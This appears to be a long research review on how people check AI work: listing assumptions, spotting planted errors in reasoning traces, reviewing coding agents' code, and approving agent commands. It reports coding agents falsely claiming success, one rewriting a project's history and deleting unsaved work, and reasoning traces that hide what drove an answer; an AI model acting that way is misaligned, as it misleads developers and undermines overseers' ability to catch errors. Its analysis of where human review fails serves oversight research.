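A reviewer is more likely to object if she can see what difference the assumption makes. One participant in the earlier ChatGPT sessions noticed that the United States was missing from a set of maps and asked whether it was missing from the data as well. In the later experiment, another saw the genre "Unknown" in a summary of a data column and corrected the assumption at once. An average of 80 gives no such clue, but "80 if blanks count as zero, 100 if I leave them out" would show the analyst that the choice matters. *HiddenLens* (2026), a system for finding hidden assumptions in software requirements, similarly has a model write down what could go wrong if each assumption is false. Whether this raises the catch rate is untested here, and the trip to Japan shows that people can overlook a mistake they can see.

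Researchers have partly tested how the number of assumptions affects the people reviewing them. People felt significantly more overwhelmed by the phase-by-phase tool, which showed everything about the data at once, than by the chat. When Kasibatla and colleagues tried out early versions of Aporia, too many questions at once overwhelmed people, so the researchers settled on five at a time. Neither result shows that a longer list makes people miss more errors, but that seems likely. If longer programs contain assumptions at the same rate as Wu's, a 100-line analysis has about 35, and an analyst with time to check only five needs to see the most important ones.

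The AI could help choose which assumptions to show the analyst first by redoing the calculation with each one changed. For example, if changing how it treats blanks moves the average from 80 to 100, while changing how it rounds moves it by less than one, the first assumption belongs at the top of the list and the second could go in a footnote. This would rank the assumptions only by their effect on the answer. The analyst would still have to judge whether each one is right, and one with a large effect may be obviously right.

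Studies have also partly tested when people should review an AI's work, and no timing is clearly best. Kazemitabaar's participants left slightly fewer mistakes when they reviewed assumptions at every step, but the difference could be chance. In He's experiment, supervising the agent's actions helped on one task and editing its plan helped on another. Many of Kazemitabaar's participants preferred to see a result first and correct the AI afterwards, and the researchers suggest that tools could make a first attempt without interruption and then offer detailed review. That seems sensible for an average that takes seconds to recalculate, but it would be reckless for a bank transfer, because the payment must be made before anyone can review the result.

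The decisive assumption also has to be on the list if a reviewer is to correct it from the list alone. This is a logical point, and nobody here measured its effect on reviewers. An AI can list a choice only if it recognises that it made one. The AI that missed Nivea's sub-brands may have had no choice to report, because it never considered that sub-brands might exist. Suppose a list contains the decisive assumption 80% of the time, and the reviewer corrects it half the time when it is there. If she checks only the list, she catches it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5). Even if she corrected it every time it was listed, she would catch it only 80% of the time.

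A good list of assumptions might even make an analyst less likely to look beyond it, because after approving ten sensible assumptions she could easily feel that she has checked the analysis. Mammogram readers in Nottingham missed more cancers when an AI had marked other areas or nothing at all. People who read an AI's reasoning also find missing steps especially hard to notice.

Finally, the code has to do what the list describes. Kazemitabaar and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes didn't follow an assumption a participant had edited. Someone who changes "count blanks as zero" to "leave blanks out" and doesn't check the result may believe she has fixed an error that is still there. An automatic test is a better safeguard here than rereading. The analyst can run the code on the ten shops and see whether the average changes from 80 to 100.

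### Stating an assumption or asking a question

The AI could count the two blank cells as zero and report the choice, or stop and ask whether the shops were closed. Wu prefers the first approach because it takes none of the user's time up front and the report describes decisions the AI has actually made, while a question asked in advance is about what might matter.

When an AI states an assumption and keeps working, the analyst can accept it without noticing. If she copies the figure of 80 into a report without reading the note beneath it, the AI's guess goes in unchecked. She can't overlook a question in the same way if the work stops until she answers. But answering takes her time even when the AI would have guessed right, and an agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply.

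A rough calculation shows when the AI should ask the analyst about an assumption instead of just stating it. Let *p* be the chance that the assumption is wrong, *r* the chance that the analyst corrects a wrong assumption when the AI just states it, *m* the harm from leaving it wrong, and *q* the harm from interrupting her with a question. If she would answer correctly, and correcting a stated assumption takes almost no effort, asking is better when *p* × (1 − *r*) × *m* is greater than *q*.

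Suppose the AI's guess about the blanks has a 20% chance of being wrong, the analyst would correct half of such errors, a wrong average would cost the company £50, and a question would take £1 worth of her time. If the AI only states its assumption, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × £50 = £5, which is more than £1, so it should ask. If the choice is about rounding and a mistake would cost £2, the average loss is 20p and a note is enough. The result depends heavily on *r*, the share of errors the analyst corrects, and the experiments with plans suggest that it can be low.

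The calculation assumes that she knows the answer. If she doesn't know why the cells are blank, asking her may only replace the AI's guess with hers, which then looks like a deliberate decision. The AI should let her reply "I don't know" and then show her both averages.

None of these experiments directly compared asking users questions with stating assumptions for them to review. The Aporia experiment comes closest, because Claude Code's plans contained many of the choices that Aporia turned into questions. Its results favour questions for open-ended design work, but several of the programmers said they would rather use an ordinary agent for small edits or when they already had clear goals.

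Answering questions might also make people trust the final result too much. An analyst who has just explained her shops to an AI may feel that it understands them, and check its average less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (2026) gives this possibility as the reason for an experiment on how clarifying questions affect people's reliance on an AI's answers. The analyst's feeling would be partly justified, since the AI does have more information than before, but it could still make a mistake unrelated to its questions.

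An AI that asks questions first may also fail to ask about choices it later makes. In an early test on 30 tasks, Wu had a model write the questions it would ask before coding, then list the assumptions it found by inspecting the finished code. The list matched the code's actual assumptions better than the questions did, scoring 0.59 against 0.37 on a looser version of F1. A programmer who has answered every question therefore still has a reason to read the list of assumptions afterwards.

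The two approaches work well together. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a design in which the agent asks the user about any important open choice it finds in its plan before starting work that depends on the answer. Before it reports, it reviews the ambiguities it has recorded and either corrects the work, asks the user or qualifies its conclusion. In the example of the ten shops, it would ask about the blanks first, and a qualified conclusion could give both 80 and 100. However, the agent has to recognise that a choice is important, so it won't ask about or record a gap it doesn't notice.

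## Readers of AI reasoning: which errors people find

Many current models show a reasoning trace, step-by-step text alongside the answer. An analyst who reads "I counted blank cells as zero" can change the assumption and run the calculation again, but often a reader can only decide whether to believe the finished answer. Experiments with planted errors show that readers find some kinds of mistake in such text far more often than others.

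### Missing steps, contradictions and inventions

Suppose a picture shows a man cycling away from a bike rack, and the text beneath it says that his sister lent him the bike. An AI judges his behaviour unacceptable. It might go from "the bike isn't his" to "this is theft" without considering whether he had permission. It might call the owner his sister in one step and a stranger in the next, or mention a broken lock that isn't in the picture.

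In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors of these three types in an AI's reasoning about 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. Each of 800 people read one piece of reasoning with its verdict and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

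| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% is a false-alarm rate, so readers reported an error only 24 percentage points more often when a step was missing than when nothing was wrong. (Half the verdicts contradicted the benchmark the scenarios came from, so some of the false alarms may have been reasonable objections to the verdict.)

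A reader can catch a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. With an omission, the reader has nothing to compare, so they have to work out what a complete argument would contain and then notice what is missing. Radiologists face a similar problem when an AI fails to mark a cancer.

The 39.4% may understate what people can do. Park and colleagues note that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to state, as they often are in conversation. A reader looking for "a factual or logical error" might also notice a gap and not count it as one. The researchers chose moral verdicts as a worst case because they are hard to check against anything outside the text, so readers might do better with a tax calculation.

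### Confident wording and agreement

Park and colleagues also varied how certain the reasoning sounded, using words such as "perhaps" in some versions and "without doubt" in others. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The wording made no detectable difference to their agreement or trust, so asking users how much they trust a system wouldn't reveal this effect.

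These percentages seem to include the reasoning without planted errors, because the average for the three flawed types alone is about 58%. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be good. But the effect looked largest for omissions, which readers already missed most often.

Readers who missed a planted error gave average ratings of 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as readers of the clean reasoning. Those who reported the error gave 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues say that their results do not show that agreement causes inattention. Agreeing with a verdict could make people stop looking for errors, but finding an error could equally well make them agree less. An experimenter could test whether agreement causes inattention by recording each reader's own verdict before showing the AI's.

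In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, the reader missed the error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. The figure was 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. Among readers who missed the error, the share who gave such a rating was roughly similar for all three types, between 39% and 47%. So omissions seem to mislead more people because more people miss them, not because a missed omission is especially persuasive.

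### How common omissions are, and whether an AI can find them

To see which errors occur without anyone planting them, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label the reasoning of six models on 200 scenarios. Omissions, the errors that readers find least often, appeared to be the most common for every model, at roughly 56% to 68%. The paper gives this as a share of all the reasoning, but it may be a share of the errors, because a follow-up check found error rates of only 19% to 26%.

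GPT-5.2 is an imperfect judge of this. Six models given the same question as the human readers found 30% to 68% of the planted omissions and 70% to 94% of the contradictions. Their answers were also unstable. In a separate test with five attempts at each item, they found only 42% of the omissions in any attempt.

Readers' accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. When asked generally about errors, readers found 31% of omissions. When given a description of the error types, they found 79%. In both cases, they raised false alarms on 20% of clean reasoning. When asked specifically about omissions, they found 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%.

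Suppose 20 out of 100 traces contain an omission. Given the description of error types, the AI would flag about 16 of them, along with 16 sound traces. Given the question about omissions, it would flag 18 of them, along with 40 sound traces. The reader would therefore have to check 24 more false alarms to find two more real omissions, which might be worthwhile for a medical diagnosis but not for a restaurant recommendation.

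People might also find more omissions if they knew what to look for. Nobody tested this here, and Skitka's lesson about automation errors didn't help her flight crews notice events the aid had missed.

### Plans, subproblems and plain steps

Better organisation might make a long block of reasoning easier to check. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for presenting reasoning, all generated by GPT-5, with 50 participants. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. To test whether people could find errors, the researchers showed each person one problem in all six formats and planted a wrong calculation or a false premise in some of the versions.

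| Format | Preferred by | Reported an error in correct reasoning | Found the step with the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with no worked steps | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| One of several attempts, chosen by majority vote | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

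(The remaining 10% had no preference.)

Plans were the most popular format, but people located the planted error far more often in plain steps. Participants most often chose subproblems as the best format for critical evaluation, and the results partly support that choice. They located 90.5% of the errors in subproblems but also raised the most false alarms there.

Each person judged each format only once for errors, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three people. The gap between plans and plain steps in locating errors is larger and harder to dismiss. The comparison isn't perfectly even because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual questions only for subproblems and templates. Participants could also compare a flawed version with correct versions of the same solution, which a user with only one answer can't do.

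None of the planted errors was an omission. A plan might help readers catch omissions, because they could compare the planned steps with the ones the AI carried out. It would not help them notice a step missing from the plan itself, as in He's study, where participants did not notice that the second currency trade could not be made in one action.

### Reasoning written for the reader

Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, redesigned an AI's reasoning for the person checking it. Each step contained everything needed to verify it, with its goal, premises and result labeled. Users could click on a step to see which others it depended on. If they found a mistake, they could correct it there and have the AI redo the rest.

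The 80 participants each checked four school-level maths problems, two of which the AI had got wrong. Those who used the new format rated it more useful and easier to use than the other group rated ordinary step-by-step text. But they correctly judged 62% of the answers, against 68% for the other group. When participants recognised a wrong answer, they got an average of 36% of the errors corrected with the new format and 60% with the ordinary one. Neither of the last two differences was statistically significant.

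More worryingly, the paper also reports that only 13 of the 37 people with the new format recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the design helped people find errors.

The new format was about three times as long, because each step repeated information that ordinary reasoning leaves implicit. Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefits. Each step may have been easier to verify while the whole solution took more effort to check.

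### Arguments for the answer, and arguments against it

The arithmetic in those problems was simple enough for most adults to redo. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted to know what explanations do when readers can't easily work out the answer themselves. They gave secondary-school graduates problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight AI answers, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for each misjudgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

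| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against, written afterwards | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. After-the-fact explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points. The paper concludes that both made people accept more answers whether or not they were right, but these figures support that only weakly for explanations and don't support it for traces. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so small differences could easily be chance.

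Showing people arguments both for and against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance the most. People who saw both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. In the paper's example, the AI's answer is correct, and the case against it lists mistakes that would have led to other answers, such as getting a sign wrong. Readers can use the list to decide where to check, though it isn't evidence that the AI made any of those mistakes.

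People who saw traces and people who saw both sides judged the same share of answers correctly, 60.4%. Which format is better depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time, and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would judge about 69% correctly with traces and 65% with both sides. Someone who accepted every answer would get 80%. The case for showing both sides is therefore strongest where the AI is often wrong, or where accepting a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one.

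Users' ratings of helpfulness can be a poor basis for choosing a format. Readers found the after-the-fact argument helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace, even though a different model had written the argument without seeing how the first one reached its answer. Confusion was also sometimes a useful reason to doubt an answer. When readers found a trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% of answers and 67% of their judgements were right, compared with 87% and 56% when they found it helpful.

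### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an answer only to the extent that it makes the answer easier to verify. They offer this as the reason explanations often disappoint.

Their example is a maze that an AI reports has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI draws the route, she can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check is quick even if the route was hard to find, and it doesn't depend on how the AI found it. By contrast, an AI might predict that a borrower will default and explain that income and age influenced the prediction most. This explanation describes the basis of the prediction but gives a bank employee no way to check whether the borrower will default.

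Even in the maze, some answers are harder to check than others. If the AI's route crosses a wall, its explanation is wrong, but there may still be another way through. And when the AI reports that there is no way through, it can't draw a route for the reader to check.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier comparisons by whether the AI's explanation let people verify its answer. In the five where it did, the person and the AI together beat either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well with the AI's answer and confidence score as with an explanation. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, so they might have judged a borderline explanation verifiable partly because it had worked.

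The newer experiments are a better test of the argument because they came after it, and they support it with some qualifications. The order in which Park and colleagues' readers found errors fits the argument well, because contradictions and invented details give the reader something to check and omissions don't. Schröppel's trial shows that making each step verifiable isn't enough if checking the whole takes too much work. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones, although few could solve the problems. This would contradict a strict version of the argument but is compatible with Fok and Weld's, which treats verification as a matter of degree. For example, someone who can't solve an integral may still spot a mistake in one line of the solution.

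A loose version of the argument is harder to refute, because almost any explanation that helps could count as having made verification a little easier. The step-by-step explanations that seemed to help radiologists are hard to classify for this reason, especially since the AI's diagnoses were also better when it gave such explanations. The argument is most useful if a designer applies it before an experiment, by asking what the reader could compare the explanation with and how long that would take.

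### Measuring error verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure called error verifiability, which is how well a model's explanations help people judge its answers. A rater first judges answers without explanations, which sorts the answers into four groups: right answers accepted, right answers rejected, wrong answers accepted and wrong answers rejected. The score is the share of answers that raters judge correctly when they see the explanations, averaged over the four groups.

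Suppose those shares are 95%, 70%, 80% and 25%. The score is (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.80 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.675, and the 25% means that the explanations rarely helped the rater find an error she had missed. A rater who accepts everything gets 1 in both groups of right answers and 0 in both groups of wrong ones, so her score is 0.5 however accurate the model is. The measure resembles the catch rate in this respect, but it also counts the ruined right answers.

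Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five sets of maths and factual questions. The more accurate models tended to have lower scores, mainly because raters did worse on those models' wrong answers. Better models may write more convincing justifications for their mistakes, or they may make mistakes only on harder questions, which would be difficult to judge however the model justified its answer. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. Either way, the errors left for a reviewer to find are harder to recognise.

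Rewriting explanations to make them simpler or better organised didn't reliably help, and on school-level maths it lowered the scores of all three models tested. Making the AI sound less sure when it was less confident hardly helped either, because its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. A change of tone, such as removing "without doubt", may therefore make readers more critical without showing them which answers are wrong.

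New information did help. For maths, the researchers had a model compare its answer with several other attempts at the same problem and note any disagreements in the explanation. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. These changes raised scores by a modest but consistent 0.02 to 0.09. The results also fit Fok and Weld's argument, since both methods give the reader something to compare the answer with.

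All these scores come from ratings by three language models. In a small human test, 19 students judged 83.6% of maths answers correctly without explanations and 80.9% with them, so the explanations didn't help people who could check the answers themselves. The models agreed only moderately with the students, and nobody has shown that the rewritten explanations help people as much as they helped the models.

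In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a tool that gives readers outside checks on an AI's reasoning. Nine experienced users they had surveyed complained that long traces overwhelmed them and that they had to look things up elsewhere. The tool splits a trace into steps, searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its stated premises. The logic test could expose some omissions, such as a step from "the bike isn't his" to "this is theft", because the first doesn't imply the second. It wouldn't reveal a relevant fact that the AI never considered if the remaining steps followed from each other. The 16 people interviewed about the tool found it useful, but trials of other formats show that this is weak evidence that it helps people catch errors.

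### Why a trace may not show how the AI got its answer

A language model computes its output through a very large number of numerical operations, and a trace is part of that output. Writing intermediate steps can help the model reach a right answer, but the steps may not describe everything that influenced that answer. For example, if a user says she thinks the answer is B, the model might choose B because of her remark and then write a page of algebra to support it without mentioning the remark.

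Palod and colleagues cite research in which models reached correct answers after nonsensical traces, and other work that found only a loose link between the correctness of a trace and that of its answer. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the original traces. A reader of a summary is two levels removed from the computation and can't tell whether a missing step was absent from the trace or left out of the summary.

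Whether an AI's stated reasoning shows how it reached its answer matters less for judging that answer than for predicting what the AI will do next. A valid route through a maze is valid however the AI found it, and a proof with no gaps is a proof even if the model guessed the result. But if a bank's AI rejects an applicant and gives her income as the reason, an employee can check the income figure and still not know whether the AI would have accepted her if she had earned more.

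## Programmers: reviewing the work of coding agents

Programmers can run an AI's code and see what it does, which makes the code easier to check than an AI's reason for rejecting a loan. They automate much of this checking with tests, small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. But a test covers only the cases its author thought of, so code can pass every test and still be wrong.

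### Mistakes that pass the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, and on two others it contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. On the remaining two, the code failed the tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They couldn't move on until the tests passed, but the researchers warned them that the tests covered only basic functions.

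Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. For 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The catch rate ranged from 1 in 12 to 9 in 12, depending on the defect. In the hardest task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in a gym-style timetable, but it also merged back-to-back classes, so a class ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00 became one long class. Reviewers were about as confident on this task as on the others. Because the catch rate varied so much, the overall figure of 39% depends as much on the researchers' choice of defects as on the reviewers.

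### One defect through each stage of review

In the billing task, the code had to add up each customer's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds, so if a customer paid £30 and got £30 back, it gave a total of £30 instead of zero.

The code passes the supplied tests, so a reviewer who runs only those won't find the defect that way. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" may not reveal it either. Testing a cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but the code meets it. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the defect if the reviewer realises the total should be zero. She then has to repair the code.

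Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 silent-defect tasks through these stages. Their counts show where each review ended:

| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
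| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Over half of the misses came from people who did extra checking but never asked what in particular might be wrong. Only six came from people who did no extra checking. This may be why the word "Verify" didn't help Skitka's flight crews, since it doesn't specify what to check. Asking reviewers to pick one requirement and invent an input that would make the code violate it might work better. One participant did this without prompting, after noticing that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters. The code failed on the mixed input.

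The second half of the experiment gives this idea some support. After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and the catch rate rose from 10 out of 36 to 18 out of 35. They did extra checks about as often as before (roughly 92% of the time), but more of those checks addressed a specific requirement, and participants recognised more of the defects their checks exposed. The experiment had no group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Some participants also grew suspicious, including one who said the results suggested "there might be a trap in the questions".

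### Skill, time and a recent failure

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. These percentages are rough because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but they fit the pattern among radiologists reading mammograms. Experience with AI agents had no detectable link with success. A company choosing people to review an agent's code should therefore probably look for programming skill before familiarity with agents.

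Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone on the repair itself, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewing would have caught more. Participants also spent 62% of their time not typing on the successful tasks, compared with 43% on the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught the defect than their confidence was. Those ratings averaged 4.14 out of 5 for defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed.

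A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This looks like the automation complacency in the 1993 monitoring experiment, except that a single success brought it on.

However, the 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure, so if the effect of a failure simply wore off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%. Oddly, it fell to 9%. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a significant difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the evidence suggestive, and a larger experiment could easily find a smaller effect or none.

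The participants also worked on short exercises with nothing at stake. Several said they would have checked more carefully if the code had mattered. But a real project may contain thousands of lines that the reviewer has never read, which makes it harder to think of the right test.

### Losing track of one's own program

A reviewer can invent the refund test only if they know what the program should do, and knowing how the code does it helps. Programmers used to gain this knowledge by writing the code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they still have it when an agent writes the code.

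The researchers gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web page for a game like noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their files directly. The rest used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by current standards. Afterwards, the students took an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for.

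Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements than those who used a chatbot, but they understood their code much less well, scoring more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user understood their program better than almost four in five agent users understood theirs.

Then everyone had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did slightly better because they started from better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally good, the agent users did worse. Balepur and colleagues conclude that the agent's better code and the students' weaker understanding of it roughly cancelled out.

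Reviewing each change didn't fully make up for not writing the code. The seven agent users who accepted changes file by file got 78% of the questions right, against 66% for the 20 who clicked "accept all" and 62% for the six who sometimes accepted changes by typing their next request. (Some students did more than one of these.) The file-by-file reviewers knew more about web programming to begin with, so careful reviewing may not be what raised their scores. They still scored below the average chatbot user.

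It is less clear how much this loss of understanding harms reviewing. Half of the questions tested recall, but a reviewer can look at the code and doesn't need to remember a function's name. The questions closest to a reviewer's work asked what would happen if a piece of the code changed, and these were the only type on which agent users were not clearly at a disadvantage. The experiment also didn't test whether students could find mistakes. Still, students who used the agent and had done badly on a test of background knowledge submitted programs about as good as everyone else's but understood them less, so a manager who judges programmers by the code they hand in could easily pick a reviewer who can't explain it.

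The students knew they understood less when they used the agent, but they still preferred working with it. One asked what the point was of learning all this when the AI could build it.

### What developers correct in real sessions

Records of ordinary work can show which problems developers run into, whereas in an experiment the researchers choose the defects. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents from 1,639 software projects. They used a language model to identify 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. Two experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine.

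Faulty code appeared in 18% of the episodes. More often, the agent broke an explicit instruction (38%), misread what the developer wanted (27%) or gave a false account of its own work (23%). An episode could involve more than one problem. Most of the false accounts were premature claims of success, such as a report that an upload had worked when the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

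The log shows that someone fixed the problem in only 9% of the episodes. In the rest, the developer may have fixed it without saying so, or given up. In 91% of the episodes with a recorded fix, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. These figures are weak evidence that agents rarely notice their own mistakes, because they largely follow from the method. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if the developer had objected, which excludes any mistake that an agent found and fixed before anyone complained.

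For the same reason, the logs can't be used to calculate what share of agents' mistakes developers catch. If an agent wrote billing code that ignored refunds and the developer didn't notice, the session would look like a success. If the developer spotted the mistake and corrected it by hand without mentioning it, the logs wouldn't show that either. The sessions also come from people who chose to publish their logs, who may work differently from programmers working on a company's private code.

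Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message they sent, which suggests that the agents improved. But a growing share of the objections concerned agents' false accounts of their work. That share could have grown just because other problems became rarer, and when Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and the command line separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either. Even so, a false "done" does particular harm to reviewing, because many people use the agent's report to decide whether to look at the code.

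In nine in ten episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, including one kind in which the agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. In principle, a person can prevent such damage by stopping the agent before it acts.

### Approving commands one at a time

Many coding agents ask for permission before running a command that could change or delete something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

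A 97% approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. A user may also reject a plan because she has changed her mind about what she wants, so the 39% doesn't measure errors caught. The experiment with six simulated everyday tasks found that people distrusted good and bad plans about equally often.

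In a more direct test, Anthropic had an outside firm pay 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent. Once in each session, the firm replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% of those that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

These figures call for some caution. Anthropic published them to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review the requests badly. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where none of their own files were at risk. Those who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. Still, the drop is consistent with the results on people monitoring machines.

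Plans may get more scrutiny partly because there are fewer of them and because they describe something the user cares about, while a single command is often hard to judge without knowing the agent's goal. If so, an agent that asked rarely, and only about actions that are hard to undo, might get more careful answers.

### More code than people can read

In most companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer by using AI. Ten months later, the company had roughly reached the goal, and AI was writing about 90% of the pull requests.

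The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The pull requests also got longer, from a median of 35 changed lines to 61. Reviewing changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
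| A review by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The shares don't reflect growth in the number of pull requests. For every 100 in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, roughly a ninefold increase, while the number with a written comment rose from 39 to 65.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and still approve it without comment, so these records can't show how many approvals were a formality.

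He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could manage with less human review than it had before, or that the AI reviews made up for the loss. But programmers reverse or fix a change only after someone notices a problem. A defect like the missing refunds could stay in the product for months without affecting either figure, and less careful reviewing would make that more likely. These measures also don't show whether the code is getting harder to maintain.

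The company is also unusual because it gave its developers unlimited use of commercial AI tools and was keen for them to succeed. A company with less money for tools would probably see a smaller increase in pull requests.

### Can an agent check its own code?

If people can't review everything, the obvious alternative is to have an agent review it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested ten current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on programming work and then on reviewing it.

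Researchers built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. An agent worked through each chain in order, starting every request from the code left by the previous ones, and nobody told it whether its work was right. Hidden tests written by the projects' developers checked each step. The agents completed about 95% of requests when each request started from the developers' code, but only 51% of the chains.

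The 51% doesn't show that one mistake leads to another, because a chain has 20 chances to fail. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would get through all 20 without an error only 36% of the time. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison, in which the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often on code with an undetected mistake in it than on the developers' code. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it.

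The agents usually tested their own work before submitting it, but this barely reduced the number of mistakes they missed. An agent that treats a refund as the same thing as a cancellation will probably write a test based on the same assumption, so its code will pass.

In the reviewing experiment, each of the ten models judged 2,180 finished pieces of work, some of them its own. Half were wrong, and each wrong piece was paired with a correct one by the same model for the same request. The reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting everything. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong work. The other three were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work. Every model's rejection rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for wrong work than for correct work.

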